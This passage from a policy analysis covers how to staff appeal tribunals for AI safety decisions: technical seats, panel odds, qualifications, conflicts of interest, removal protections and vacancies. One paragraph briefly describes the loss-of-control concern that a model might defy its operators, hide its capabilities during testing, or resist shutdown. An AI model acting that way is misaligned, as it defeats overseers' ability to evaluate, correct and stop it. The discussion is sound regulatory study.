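| Seat on every panel | "At least one member of each panel shall be a technical member." | A technical vote in every appeal that a panel hears | Give the case to one member, or define "technical" loosely |
| Quota in the pool | "At least four members of the tribunal shall be technical members." | Some technical members somewhere in the tribunal | Assign the case to the others |
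| Duty to have regard to expertise | "In choosing a panel, the president shall have regard to the need for technical expertise." | That the president thinks about expertise | Think about it, then choose three lawyers |
| Power to appoint experts | "The president may appoint an expert to advise the tribunal." | Nothing | Leave the power unused |

Other parts of the statute can weaken a guarantee of a technical seat on every panel. If the law also lets one member decide a case alone, the tribunal's president can avoid filling the seat by not forming a panel. If the law defines expertise as broadly as the statute for India's environmental tribunal does, a retired administrator can fill the seat.

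A duty to have regard to the need for technical expertise is easy to satisfy. A president who writes "I have considered the need for technical expertise, and the parties' experts will be enough" has probably complied. A much stronger rule would require the president to seat a technical member unless there is a good reason not to, and to give the parties that reason in writing before the hearing.

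Some flexibility is reasonable, because some appeals are only about whether the regulator served a notice on time, and a biologist would add nothing. The law can list those cases as exceptions, much as the European Patent Office sends mainly procedural disputes to a board of lawyers. A general discretion to leave out technical members would cover every appeal, not just the cases legislators had in mind.

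### Why a quota in the pool is weaker

In the earlier example of the AI Judges, a panel of three drawn by lot from a pool of 12 with 4 technical members had a 25 per cent chance of including none of them, because 56 of the 220 possible panels have only non-technical members. Of the other panels, 112 have one technical member, 48 have two and 4 have three.

The tribunal meets its quota in all 220 cases, but over ten appeals there is about a 95 per cent chance that at least one goes to a panel with no technical member.

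The odds of drawing a particular specialism are worse. If only 2 of the 12 members know biology, 55 per cent of draws (120 of the 220 possible three-member panels) produce a panel with no biologist.

Reserving one seat per panel only prevents some panels from having two or three technical members while others have none. It would not give the technical members more work. The average panel in this example already has one of them (3 × 4 ÷ 12), and each sits on a quarter of the appeals with or without the reserved seat.

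A quota for the whole pool guarantees a technical member on every panel only if there are too few non-technical members to fill a panel. A pool of 12 with panels of three would need at least 10 technical members.

Many tribunals choose their panels instead of drawing lots. A careful president would do better than these odds, but the parties would be relying on that care. A president could also do worse than chance if the technical members were busy or had a reputation for being difficult. A tribunal that prefers lots can draw one technical member and two others separately, which leaves 112 possible panels.

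A law that reserves technical seats also needs a quota for technical members in the pool, because the president cannot fill those seats from a pool that has none.

### Canada's abandoned tribunal

Canada's *Bill C-27* (2022) combined a new privacy law, a tribunal for privacy appeals and a law on AI. It used a quota for tribunal seats. According to the Library of Parliament's summary, the federal cabinet would have appointed three to six members, at least three of them with experience in information and privacy law. The chairperson would have assigned cases, and members could have heard them alone or in panels.

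The strength of this quota depended on how many members the cabinet appointed. If it appointed three, all of them would have needed privacy experience, so every panel would have had it. If it appointed six and only three had that experience, a member picked at random to sit alone would have had a 50% chance of lacking it. Of the 20 possible three-member panels, only one would have had no experienced member, but 10 would have had a majority without privacy experience.

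The bill would have let a minister order a company to stop using a high-impact AI system that created a serious risk of imminent harm, but the tribunal would have ruled only on privacy appeals and penalties, not on appeals about AI systems. In February 2024 the law scholar Ignacio Cofone suggested changing this, preferably by making the planned AI commissioner an independent officer (openparliament.ca, 2024). His second choice was to move some of the commissioner's powers to the tribunal and raise the proportion of experts on it.

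The government defended the tribunal as a dedicated expert body. In a passage on openparliament.ca, it argued that this expertise would come partly from the three experienced members and partly from hearing every case under the privacy law. It said the tribunal would quickly learn to recognise common patterns, whereas a general court might not see several cases in the same field. The government also thought members could develop expertise in setting penalties.

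Learning on the job is a reasonable plan for members who hear privacy complaints, which tend to be numerous and similar, but it is less suited to an AI tribunal with few appeals. Learning about software flaws in one case would help a member little in a dispute about biological viruses.

On May 29, 2024, Conservative MP Brad Vis criticized the quota because up to half of the members would not have to be experts and could in theory be "Joe Blow off the street" (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence*, 2024). Samir Chhabra, an official in the industry department, replied that the cabinet's appointment process was rigorous and that people with other backgrounds, such as software engineering, "could be helpful". Vis did not trust the process to work that well. Chhabra may have predicted the appointments accurately, but the bill did not require the cabinet to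 appoint any engineers.

The quota also covered the wrong kind of expertise for technical disputes. At another meeting (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #124 for Industry, Science and Technology*), Chhabra said that expert members would need to understand cybersecurity and the techniques for removing people's identities from data. But the bill counted only experience in information and privacy law, so an engineer who had spent ten years building those techniques would not have counted towards the quota.

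Tech Newsday's *Provincial privacy commissioners oppose proposed federal privacy tribunal* (2023) reports that the commissioners of Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec opposed the tribunal and wanted appeals to go straight to a court. That would have avoided the argument about quotas, but it would also have removed any guarantee of expertise on the bench.

The bill died in committee when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Its successor, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026), was introduced in June 2026. Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation* (2026) confirms that it has no tribunal of the earlier kind. A new commission would enforce the privacy law and review its own enforcement decisions. The commissioner who issues a notice of contravention could not hear the review, but another member of the commission could, alone or on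 a panel. The bill's review provisions do not require that member to have any particular expertise.

The Government of Canada (2026) argues that a single commission for privacy and online safety can draw on its members' "diverse expertise". But the commission would have only five members, and Geist (2026) objects in *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator* that most of them would focus on policing online content. Excluding the commissioner, at most four members could hear a review. If one of the four were an engineer and the chair picked a single reviewer without regard to training, the engineer would miss three out of four reviews on average.

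### The Cayman Islands bill

The Cayman Islands Parliament's *Administrative Appeals Tribunal Bill, 2025* guarantees that a legal member will hear every appeal, but it does not guarantee a seat for any other kind of member. It replaces several specialist tribunals with one. According to the Cayman Islands Government's *Appeals Tribunal*, the reform began with a review of the separate bodies for planning, immigration, labour and other appeals.

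Under clause 27, the tribunal's President assigns one or more members to each appeal. A member who sits alone must be the President, the Deputy President or a legal member. If several sit, their number must be odd and at least one must come from that group of lawyers. The bill calls the non-lawyers "ordinary members" and sets no minimum number of them. One lawyer or three lawyers together could therefore hear an appeal about a technical subject.

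The bill also defines lawyers more strictly than other specialists. A legal member must be a qualified attorney with at least five years' experience, while an ordinary member needs only "significant experience or qualifications relevant to the work of the Tribunal". Because the tribunal hears many kinds of appeal, an immigration expert would qualify, and clause 27 would not stop the President from assigning that person to a dispute about software.

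For specialist help, the bill relies on assessors, whom the President may appoint but does not have to. An assessor can give expert evidence, advise the tribunal, or investigate a question and write a report. Neither side can insist on one. The tribunal can make a party pay the assessor's costs if it has warned that party beforehand, so a small company might prefer not to ask for one.

A legislature could still add technical seats for AI cases without amending the tribunal's own law. Clause 3 lets any Act that sends appeals to the tribunal modify the general rules, and that Act prevails if the two conflict. An AI Act that required technical members would probably need to widen the grounds of appeal too. The bill allows appeals only for legal error, unreasonableness and unfair procedure unless the other Act adds more, and a technical member would have less to do in an appeal limited to those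 grounds.

The Cayman parliament passed the bill on March 10, 2026, according to the Cayman Islands Government's *In Case You Missed It* (2026). An undated government list includes the Act among those not yet in force.

### Who counts as technical

A statute can easily define a lawyer, because a professional body decides who may practise. Nobody licenses AI testers, so the statute has to set its own criteria for them. It can require a degree, years of practice, recent hands-on work or experience in a named field. The table applies these criteria to four invented candidates.

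| Candidate | Science or engineering degree | Five years of technical practice | Hands-on work in the past three years | Named field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired official with a physics degree who managed technology policy for 12 years | Yes | No | No | None |
| Virologist who does laboratory work but has never tested an AI model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Biology |
| Self-taught security researcher who has worked for eight years and now tests models | No | Yes | Yes | Cybersecurity and model evaluation |
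| Machine-learning professor who last ran an experiment eight years ago | Yes | Yes | No | Model evaluation, but out of date |

A degree is easy to check, but requiring one would admit an official who has a degree and exclude a security researcher who doesn't, even though the researcher probably knows more about how attackers get past a chatbot's safeguards. The rule should therefore accept long experience in place of a degree.

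Requiring years of practice works as a test only if the law defines what counts as practice. An official who has only managed, funded or advised on technical work could claim 12 years "in technology" unless the rule excludes those activities.

Recent hands-on work matters more in AI than in older fields because the methods of testing models can change within months. If the law requires technical work within the three years before appointment and checks only then, a member could be judging test results eight years after last running a test by the end of a five-year term. It is safer to check again each time the president assigns a case. A full-time member would then need a way to stay current, such as regular work in a university or public laboratory that has no connection with the regulator.

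Naming a field stops the president from treating all scientists as interchangeable, but any list of fields will go out of date. One solution is to put the general test in the Act and let a minister add fields by regulation. The qualifications should stay in the Act, where a minister cannot quietly relax them. The Australian Government's *Administrative Review Tribunal Regulations 2024* (2024) take a similar approach, defining "qualification requirements" for each grade of member by reference to the Act.

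### Matching the member to the dispute

AI safety disputes are too varied for one type of expert. In a cybersecurity case, the panel may have to decide whether the flaws a model finds can be turned into working attacks, a question no independent party answered about Fable 5. In a biology case, it may have to decide whether the model's answers help with a difficult laboratory step more than a textbook would. Some disputes are about model evaluation, such as whether the testers asked enough questions and marked the answers properly.

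Loss of control is the hardest field to staff. The concern is that a model might act against its operators' instructions, hide what it can do during a test or resist being switched off. The evidence usually comes from invented scenarios, and the panel has to judge whether a model's behaviour in them predicts its behaviour in ordinary use. Few people have studied this for long, and no standard degree covers it.

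Reserving a technical seat is not enough if the tribunal has four technical members who each know a different one of these fields. If it chooses among them by lot, it will seat someone from the wrong field in three out of four cases, on average.

The president also has to identify the right field, and the parties may disagree about it. In the earlier example of the chatbot that gave help with growing a virus, the regulator would call the case biological. But only the developer's argument about textbooks needs a biologist. The arguments about the testers' settings and the patch need someone who understands how to test models.

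If the field of expertise for a technical seat depended only on the regulator's description of the danger, or only on the developer's grounds of appeal, the party that wrote the document could influence who sat on the panel through its wording. The president should therefore read both documents, propose a field and let each side comment.

Choosing specialists is easier when a panel has two technical seats. One seat can always go to a specialist in model evaluation, because almost every safety decision about a model depends on tests. The other can go to a specialist in the risk in dispute, though the rule should not define that specialty too narrowly. An AI tribunal that required a specialist in one type of filter, for instance, would soon run out of people, as Canada's transport tribunal did for aviation cases in French.

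### A sample rule

The following rule is for a tribunal with panels of three and a deadline of about 30 days.

1. **Seat.** One legal member and two technical members shall hear and decide each appeal against a safety decision. The only exceptions are the procedural disputes listed in the schedule to this Act.
2. **Field.** A technical member qualifies in a field if he or she has a relevant degree and five years of technical practice in that field, or eight years of technical practice without a degree. The member must also have personally designed, run or analysed tests or experiments in the field within the three years before the president assigns the appeal. Managing, funding or advising on such work is not technical practice. The fields are cybersecurity, biology, model evaluation and loss of control. The minister may add fields by regulation.
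3. **Matching.** One technical member shall qualify in model evaluation and the other in the field of the main risk in dispute. If the dispute is only about testing methods, both may qualify in model evaluation. Within two days of receiving an appeal, the president shall send the parties the proposed field, the members' names and a summary of their qualifications. The parties may object within two days, and the president shall reply in writing within one day.
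4. **Substitutes.** If a technical member cannot sit, the president shall assign another who qualifies in the same field. If none is available within three days, the president may assign a technical member from another field, and shall then appoint an assessor from the missing field. The parties may read and answer the assessor's advice.
5. **Breach.** If a panel does not meet these requirements, its decision is invalid, provided that a party objected within two days of learning of the fault. A court shall send the appeal to a properly composed panel, which shall decide it within 14 days. Unless the court suspends it, the safety decision remains in force until then or until it expires. No general provision that protects the tribunal's decisions from vacancies or defective appointments applies to a breach of this section.

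The seat clause fixes the make-up of the whole panel, so the president cannot avoid the technical members by hearing the case alone. It covers only the decision on the appeal, so a separate rule could let one member give urgent directions. The schedule of exceptions should be short and specific, listing matters such as disputes about late filing or unpaid fees.

The field clause would exclude the table's retired official and professor but admit its virologist and self-taught researcher. It lets the minister add fields but not remove them, so that a government cannot delete biology from the list shortly before an appeal about a biological risk.

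The matching clause gives the parties the members' qualifications early enough to object to the panel. In the earlier example, the developer appealed on day 8 and a decision was due by day 38. The president would propose a panel by day 10, the parties would object by day 12, and the president would reply by day 13, leaving 25 days for the hearing and the decision. Losing five days is noticeable, but a later court dispute about the panel's expertise would take much longer.

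The substitutes clause never allows a non-technical member to take a technical seat. Its fallback is weaker than the main rule, because the assessor has no vote. But without a fallback, one biologist's illness could stop the tribunal from deciding an urgent case.

Without the breach clause, a court might treat the earlier clauses as mere guidance. General tribunal laws often protect decisions from small mistakes. Under clause 16 of the Cayman bill, for example, a vacancy or a defect in a member's appointment does not by itself affect the tribunal's power to act. That is sensible when someone signed an appointment letter late, but a regulator could cite a similar clause to defend a decision by a panel whose "technical" member had no technical training.

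The two-day limit on objections stops a developer from noticing the fault, saying nothing and complaining only after losing. Keeping the safety decision in force prevents a tribunal's mistake from putting a dangerous model back on the market. However, a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act lasts only 45 days. If a panel ruled on day 38 and a court sent the case back the same day, the new panel would have until day 52, so the regulator would need a final order before day 45 to keep the restrictions in place.

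## Recruiting technical members and keeping them independent

A law can reserve seats for technical members, but the tribunal still has to find people to fill them. Most qualified people work for AI developers, own shares in them, or are paid by them to test models. Rules that exclude these people protect a panel's independence but leave fewer candidates.

### Why there are few candidates

People learn to test advanced models mainly by doing it, and only developers, government institutes and a few independent evaluators do much of it. IFP, a Washington think tank, explains that testers have to try different set-ups to find out what a model can do at its best, then read hundreds of pages of its written reasoning to check how it reached its answers. Companies also keep much of what they know about their models secret from competitors. A university statistician could spot a weak sample in a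 test report and still not realise that a better set-up would have doubled the score.

Government pay makes recruitment harder. IFP assumes a technical hire at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would earn $195,200, the top of the highest grade on the ordinary federal scale. Overheads bring the full cost to about $350,000. IFP thinks that to compete with industry, where people often receive part of their pay in shares, CAISI would have to pay senior researchers more than that scale allows. The 150 per cent rate in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would raise the salary to about $293,000. An early draft of the FRONTIER Act also let the government pay technical experts above the normal scale, but the bill introduced in July 2026 does not.

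The UK's AI Security Institute adds a "technical allowance" to base salaries. In its August 2026 advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance adds £70,395. A tribunal without the power to pay such an allowance would offer the same person about half as much at that level.

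The UK institute is also probably much larger than its US counterpart, CAISI. DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, reports that the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. CAISI has about $15 million a year, according to IFP. That would pay for about 43 technical staff at $350,000 each if the centre spent its whole budget on them. The president's request of $27 million for 2027 would pay for about 77 on the same assumptions.

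Staff at these institutes have the right skills and don't work for the industry, but regulators will often rely on the institutes' tests. If a UK regulator restricted a model because of the institute's findings, a panel member borrowed from the institute would be judging colleagues' work. Ministers or officials may also control what the institute publishes. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter in June asking the White House about reports that someone had directed CAISI to stop publishing its test findings. A scientist on loan from an office under such an instruction would not look independent to a developer.

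### What each safeguard costs

Banning members from owning shares in AI companies removes the most obvious conflict of interest. If a developer's shares fell by 10 per cent after a ruling, a member who owned $2 million of them would lose $200,000. A member with $500,000 in a broad investment fund that held 4 per cent of its assets in the same company would lose $2,000. A sensible rule would therefore ban direct holdings but allow diversified funds. It should also cover spouses, because members could otherwise transfer their shares to them.

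A requirement to sell shares mainly burdens people who have recently left a developer. They may be unable to sell shares in a private company quickly, and a sale can bring a large tax bill. The law could defer the tax and give new members a year to sell, but bar them from any case that affects the company until they do.

**Cooling-off before service.** The Center for AI Policy's three-year bar on people from leading AI laboratories would be hard to combine with the earlier sample rule, which requires hands-on technical work in the same three years. Only people who had done that work at universities, government institutes, independent evaluators or smaller companies would satisfy both.

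A narrower rule would let former laboratory staff join the tribunal but bar them from cases about their old employer for, say, five years. The tribunal would gain people with recent experience. However, a former employee's loyalties may still affect a case about a rival, so the rule would work best for people who have sold their shares.

**Cooling-off after service.** A member who hopes to work for a developer after leaving the appeal body has a reason to favor it while serving. The 2024 bill combined a three-year lobbying ban with a rule that former senior officials could accept only "reasonable compensation". Zvi worried about the revolving door between government and industry, but also that these rules were too harsh. The rules would still have allowed a former official to take a research job at a developer immediately, at a normal salary.

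A ban on taking such jobs would be stronger, but few specialists would accept a five-year post if they could not return to their profession afterwards. The tribunal could pay departing members half of the $195,200 salary, or $97,600, to wait a year before taking such a job. If four full-time members served five-year terms, an average of 0.8 would leave each year, so the payments would cost about $78,000 a year.

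**Recusal.** Another option is for members to stand aside only from cases in which they have a conflict. This keeps more people in the pool, but the panel may lack the right specialist when a case arrives. Suppose a tribunal has two biologists, there are six leading developers, and each biologist has ties to two of them. If those ties are independent, then in one case out of nine, on average, neither biologist can sit.

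An AI tribunal may have only a few appeals a year, so part-time technical members could cost much less than full-time ones. If it had six appeals, and two technical members spent 15 days on each, it would need 180 days of their time. At IFP's full cost per member, that is about $240,000 a year. Four full-time members, one for each field in the sample rule, would cost $1.4 million and have about 45 days of casework each. Part-time members can also keep testing models, which keeps their knowledge current but creates the conflict of interest.

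A university can lend a scientist to the tribunal on secondment for a year or two. The scientist keeps a permanent job to return to, which reduces the temptation to please a future employer. Governments already recruit technical staff this way: the UK institute takes people on secondment, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offers guest-researcher arrangements. IFP regards temporary assignments as a stopgap that could not staff even a small version of CAISI, but a tribunal needs far fewer people, so secondment suits it better. The tribunal would still have to ask whether the scientist's laboratory receives money or free computing from a developer.

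A foreign member may have no connection with the domestic industry, and a small country may have no other way to find a specialist in loss of control. But the member's home country may have developers that compete with the one in the case. The government may also restrict foreigners' access to the evidence. Under Commerce's first Fable letter, a foreign panel member could not have tried the model without special permission.

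### The Unified Patent Court's part-time judges

The Unified Patent Court, which opened in 2023 and decides patent disputes for a group of EU countries, faced the same shortage on a larger scale. Its technical judges vote alongside legal judges. Klos (2022), in *Patent attorney dominance among UPC technical judges leads to conflict debate*, reported that 43 of the first 51 technical judges the court selected were working patent attorneys, 35 in private practice and eight at companies such as Nokia, Airbus and 3M. Only seven of the 51 were serving judges.

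Critics objected within hours. Marcel Xavier Peigné, who works for a patent firm, pointed out that an attorney with no conflict in a case still has an interest in how the law develops, because a ruling can help a client in another dispute. Recusal cannot solve this because it depends on a link to the parties. Kluwer Patent Blog's *The UPC* accepted that part-time posts made sense while the caseload was unknown, but called them unsustainable in the long run. The critics were objecting to a possible problem, as the court had not yet heard a case.

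Johannes Karcher, the vice-chair of the committee that appoints the judges, replied that the court had to cover some 50 fields of technology and so needed part-time judges at first. He also pointed to the rules on impartiality. EPO's *Statute of the Unified Patent Court* lets either side object to a judge if it has good reason to suspect partiality, and a committee of the court settles any difficulty.

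Partners at the attorneys' firms had the opposite worry, that a colleague's work as a judge on a minor case could prevent the firm from accepting a major client. For the same reason, an AI evaluator might discourage its staff from joining a tribunal.

The code of conduct that the Unified Patent Court (2023) adopted in April 2023 bars part-time technical judges from representing anyone in any case before the court, or advising on a case pending there. This does not stop a judge's colleagues from appearing. The code also lists connections that may justify doubts about a judge. The table shows the main ones, with the nearest equivalent for a technical member of an AI panel.

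| Connection in the patent code | How far back it counts | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Judge worked for a party or sat on its governing body | 5 years | Member worked for the developer |
| Judge or judge's firm acted for or against a party in another matter | 3 years | Member's organisation tested another of the developer's models |
| Judge or firm was the administrative contact for the disputed patent | 1 year | Member's organisation handled the licence paperwork |
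| Judge or firm regularly advises a party's competitor | Current work | Member's organisation regularly tests a rival's models |
| Judge publicly gave an opinion on the specific matter | No limit stated | Member posted a view on whether this model is safe |

A judge must make reasonable enquiries about these links before sitting and disclose anything doubtful. The president of the relevant court decides whether the judge can sit and, if so, tells the parties, who can still object. If they accept the judge or do not object promptly, the judge stays. After leaving, judges may not represent clients before the court for one to three years, depending on where they sat. They also may not advise a party to one of their cases for three years after the final decision.

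The parties have less say over expertise. IPPT's *UPC CFI President, 2 September 2024* (2024) reports that, in a dispute between two car-parts companies, the court's president refused to review the choice of a technical judge because the rules do not let parties make suggestions about a judge's technical background. Parties can make suggestions about an outside expert's background when the court appoints one. The earlier sample rule would let them comment on both judges and experts.

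The court also appointed 21 more technical judges, mainly from technical courts and national patent offices, for cases in which the code excludes practising attorneys (JD Supra, *UPC Insights New Technical Judges*). It still relied on practising attorneys, however. By May 2025 it had 80 technical judges, and *Unified Patent Court appoints new technically qualified judges* (Klos, 2025) described a continuing trend of appointing people who work mainly in private practice or industry. *How the UPC has evolved into an established court* (Klos, 2026) gives the number as 82, all working case by case. The 2026 budget funds the equivalent of 13 full-time technical judges, up from 9.2, so each would work about eight weeks a year if they shared the work evenly.

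An AI tribunal could copy the disclosure rules almost word for word, but the look-back periods would exclude far more people. An attorney's conflicts affect a small share of patent cases because thousands of companies own patents, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. If an independent evaluator had tested models for five of six leading developers in the past three years, its staff could face objections in cases about any of those five, and in a case about the sixth for working regularly for its competitors.

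Under the code, advising a third party in the same technical field is not enough on its own to show bias. An AI tribunal could require members to disclose past testing for a developer, and exclude them only if that work concerned the model or safeguard in dispute or supplied a large part of their income. It would also need a reserve of people from public bodies, as the patent court does.

### Appointment, term, removal and budget

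A member with no ties to industry can still depend on the government. Members may hesitate to overturn a minister's decisions if that minister can appoint them without competition, refuse to reappoint them or dismiss them. A regulator that funds a tribunal can also weaken it by delaying a test it needs or leaving it without staff.

The usual protections are an open competition run by someone other than the regulator, a fixed term, dismissal only for misconduct or incapacity, and a separate budget. A single long term is safer than two short ones because a member who cannot be reappointed has no reason to seek favour. A longer term makes the sample rule's check on recent technical work before each case more important.

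The Information Communication Technology Tribunal in Ghana's *Electronic Transactions Bill, 2025* (Ministry of Communications, 2025) has few of these protections. The bill, which is separate from the Emerging Technologies Bill, mainly covers matters such as electronic signatures and the licensing of encryption services. It also requires platforms to explain automated decisions and lets the minister issue guidelines on the ethical use of AI. The tribunal would hear appeals against the National Information Technology Agency, which issues, suspends and revokes the licences.

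Apdigh's *Tribunal Lacks Business-Critical Independence* criticises the design from the point of view of businesses that might lose a licence. Its main points match the text of the bill. The minister appoints all three members and the registrar, and the bill requires neither a competition nor approval by Parliament. The agency employs the registrar and other staff, and pays the tribunal's expenses out of its own income as part of its annual budget.

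Apdigh also objects that the members have no security of tenure, conflict rules or protection from removal, and concludes that they would serve at the minister's pleasure. The bill's sections on the tribunal do leave out all three. General Ghanaian law might supply some of them, but the gap is serious because the tribunal meets only when there is an appeal, and nothing in those sections stops the minister from choosing the members after learning who has appealed and why.

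The bill does not guarantee a technical member either. The chair must be a retired senior judge or a lawyer of at least 15 years' standing. The other two members need knowledge or experience in a listed field, and the list includes law, economics, business and public administration as well as electronic engineering, so the minister could appoint three lawyers.

Ghana's *Electronic Transactions Act, 2008* already established the tribunal, with the same requirements for the chair, so the bill would keep an old design at a time when the agency has more to regulate. The tribunal's rulings have the same effect as a High Court judgment, and either side can appeal further only on a point of law, so a biased finding about the technology would be hard to correct. The simplest fixes would be to give the tribunal its own line in the national budget, take its registrar from the courts, and appoint a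 standing pool of members for fixed terms before any appeal arrives.

### Protection from dismissal after *Trump v. Slaughter*

The U.S. Constitution now limits how far Congress can protect members from dismissal. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition agency, without giving any of the reasons its statute required. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect the agency's commissioners, and held that officials who exercise the president's executive power must be removable at will.

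The Court counted the commission's in-house hearings as executive power, along with its rulemaking and lawsuits. It stressed that the commission could, before a case reached court, require a company to comply or face fines. An AI board inside the Commerce Department with the final say on whether a model stays restricted would probably exercise the same kind of power.

Existing appeal bodies are already affected. Even before the *Slaughter* ruling, AlterNet's *Appeals court takes more power from Congress and gives it to Trump* reported a decision that the president could dismiss a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals. The law firm Ogletree Deakins expects *Slaughter* to influence the remaining litigation. The NRC's commissioners, who can review its licensing boards' rulings, had the same kind of protection from dismissal as Slaughter and have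 probably lost it too.

The Court did not decide whether Congress can restrict the removal of judges on specialist courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) adds that the ruling did not directly address "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official and can be appointed by a department head or court if Congress allows it. Earlier cases allowed Congress to restrict the removal of some inferior officers, but the reasoning in *Slaughter* may have put those cases in doubt.

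The Regulatory Review's *Preserving the Adjudicative Capacity of Non-Article III Tribunals* (2026), an essay by the law professor Samuel Estreicher, proposes three ways to preserve some of these tribunals' independence. Estreicher, who filed a brief supporting Slaughter, thinks the safest is to make a tribunal's rulings advisory, with no legal effect unless the parties accept them or a court reconsiders the matter from scratch and enforces them. But advisory members offer companies less assurance, and good candidates may not want the job.

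For AI, this could work alongside an emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can dismiss, would issue the order, and it would take effect at once. A protected panel with technical members would then publish its findings within 30 days, and the Secretary would have to answer them in writing. The Secretary could still disregard the findings, but a court would have an independent account of the tests.

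Estreicher also suggests having a court or department head appoint the people who hear cases. A new Court of Administrative Adjudications could select, discipline and protect the government's hearing judges. Congress may not be able to protect that court's members from the president, in which case pressure on them might reach the judges they supervise. Such a court would at least keep the department whose decision is under appeal from choosing the technical members.

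The remaining proposal is for a body that only decides cases. It could not make rules or impose fines, and its orders would have no force until a court enforced them. Estreicher adds that the president should be able to appoint a majority from his or her own party by the midterm elections of a first term. That condition would be awkward for an AI tribunal, because if a seat requires a loss-of-control specialist with no ties to developers, also requiring a party affiliation could leave nobody to fill it.

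Congress could instead create a specialist court modeled on the Tax Court. Tax Court judges serve 15-year terms, and the president can remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. This design offers the strongest protection if the Supreme Court allows it, but the Court has not settled that question, and developers could challenge the tribunal's early rulings on that ground alone.

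Congress can also use tools that work without limiting the president's power to remove members. The Congressional Research Service notes that it can require Senate approval of appointments, set a quorum, or require more than a simple majority for decisions. An AI statute might, for example, require at least one technical member to agree before a panel lifts an emergency order. The president could still dismiss that member, but the replacement would have to meet the same technical requirements. Rules like these can also slow a tribunal down or stop it from acting at all.

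### Security clearance

Some of the most important evidence in an AI case may be secret, such as the classified tests behind the voluntary framework. Panel members would need security clearance to see it, and so would whoever responds to it on the developer's behalf.

Model weights usually belong to the developer, and a thief could use them to run the model without its safeguards. The panel will rarely need a copy, because it can ask for a test on a secure computer that the developer or a government institute controls and then read the results. Members could review them under a strict confidentiality agreement unless the test itself is classified.

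A clearance requirement excludes some people regardless of ability. The job advertised by the UK institute requires "SC" clearance, the level for regular access to secret material, and applicants should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years. A researcher who moved to London two years ago might have to wait, even though the institute may consider applicants of any nationality. The institute sponsors successful candidates for clearance, so they don't need it beforehand.

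Vetting for the most sensitive material often takes months, which is too long for an appeal with a 30-day limit. The tribunal should therefore clear all members, including alternates, when it appoints them. It should not require the highest clearance for every seat, since many disputes will involve no classified evidence. If only two members of a pool have the highest clearance, the tribunal can keep them free for the cases that need it.

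Security clearances can also undermine members' protection from dismissal, because the government usually decides who holds one. An official who cannot remove a member could withdraw the member's clearance and keep them off every classified case. A statute could require written reasons for a withdrawal and a prompt review by someone outside the regulator, although courts are often reluctant to overrule a government on clearances.

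Restrictions on who can serve can quickly shrink the pool of candidates. Suppose 300 people in a hypothetical country can judge tests of the most advanced models, and 200 of them work for developers. Of the other 100, half work for the government institute whose tests the regulator uses. If only half of the remaining 50 can get clearance and would accept the pay, the tribunal has 25 candidates, or about six in each of the four fields. If a third of those have a conflict in a particular case, about four are left in each field.

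## Vacancies and quorum

A tribunal with only a few eligible people in each field will sometimes have vacant seats. A member's term ends, or the member resigns, falls ill or takes a job with a developer, and the government needs months to choose a successor. Most tribunals carry on with their remaining members. A tribunal with reserved technical seats may have to stop, because its quorum rules require certain kinds of members as well as a minimum number.

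Requiring specific expertise on each panel makes it more likely that vacancies will prevent an appeal body from hearing cases. If the law allows any three members to form a panel, a pool of six can lose half its members and still form one. If the law requires a lawyer, a specialist in model evaluation and a specialist in the risk in dispute, no panel can form once the pool loses the only person qualified for one of those seats, even if other members are available.

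In May 2026 the Trump administration dismissed one member of the US Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears disputes over mine safety citations. The terms of two others were due to end in August. Attorneys told Bloomberg Government's *Mine-Safety Agency Shakeup Will Bring Backlog to Review Process* (2026) that the commission would probably lose its quorum then, because commissioners must be experts in mine safety and the government had named no replacements. In late August, *Mining Matters* (2026), a podcast by the law firm Fisher Phillips, still described the loss as something that could happen soon.

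### How often a full panel can sit

Suppose each member serves four years and each replacement takes nine months. A seat then goes through a cycle of 57 months and is empty for 9 of them, or about 16 per cent of the time. A panel that needs three named seats can sit only when all three are filled:

(48 ÷ 57)³ ≈ 0.60

The panel can sit about 60 per cent of the time, so about two appeals in five arrive when it cannot. An appeal that arrives during a nine-month vacancy waits four and a half months on average for the new member, but the FRONTIER Act allows only 30 days for a decision.

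The assumptions are not pessimistic. Business Standard's *Tribunal Bill gets Parliament nod, but vacancies, infra remain key hurdles* (2026) reports that 94 of 518 posts (18 per cent) on India's tribunals were vacant in December 2025. At that rate, a panel that needs all three of its named seats filled could sit 55 per cent of the time.

Appointing one alternate for each seat greatly reduces the time it goes uncovered. If alternates also serve four years and take nine months to replace, a member and their alternate are both missing only 2.5 per cent of the time (0.16 × 0.16), so all three seats are covered about 93 per cent of the time. If any three of the same six people could hear any case, they could form a panel more than 99 per cent of the time. Reserving each seat for its own member and alternate therefore lowers the share of time a panel can sit by about six percentage points.

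A tribunal that cannot afford an alternate for every seat should start with the seats that every case needs. Under the earlier sample rule, each appeal needs a lawyer and a specialist in model evaluation, but only some need a biologist. With one lawyer and one specialist in each of the four fields, the tribunal can hear each type of case 60 per cent of the time. Adding a second lawyer and a second specialist in model evaluation raises that to 80 per cent. Reaching 93 per cent takes three more alternates, one for each of the other fields.

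Conflicts of interest reduce the cover further. In the earlier example, ties to developers alone kept both biologists out of one case in nine. If each of them is also out of office 16 per cent of the time, the share of cases in which neither can sit rises to 19 per cent.

### When terms end together

These figures assume that vacancies are independent, meaning that one empty seat does not make another more likely. In practice, vacancies often occur together because the same minister usually fills every seat, so an election or a slow department delays all the appointments. A new tribunal is especially exposed because its first members' terms will probably start and end at about the same time.

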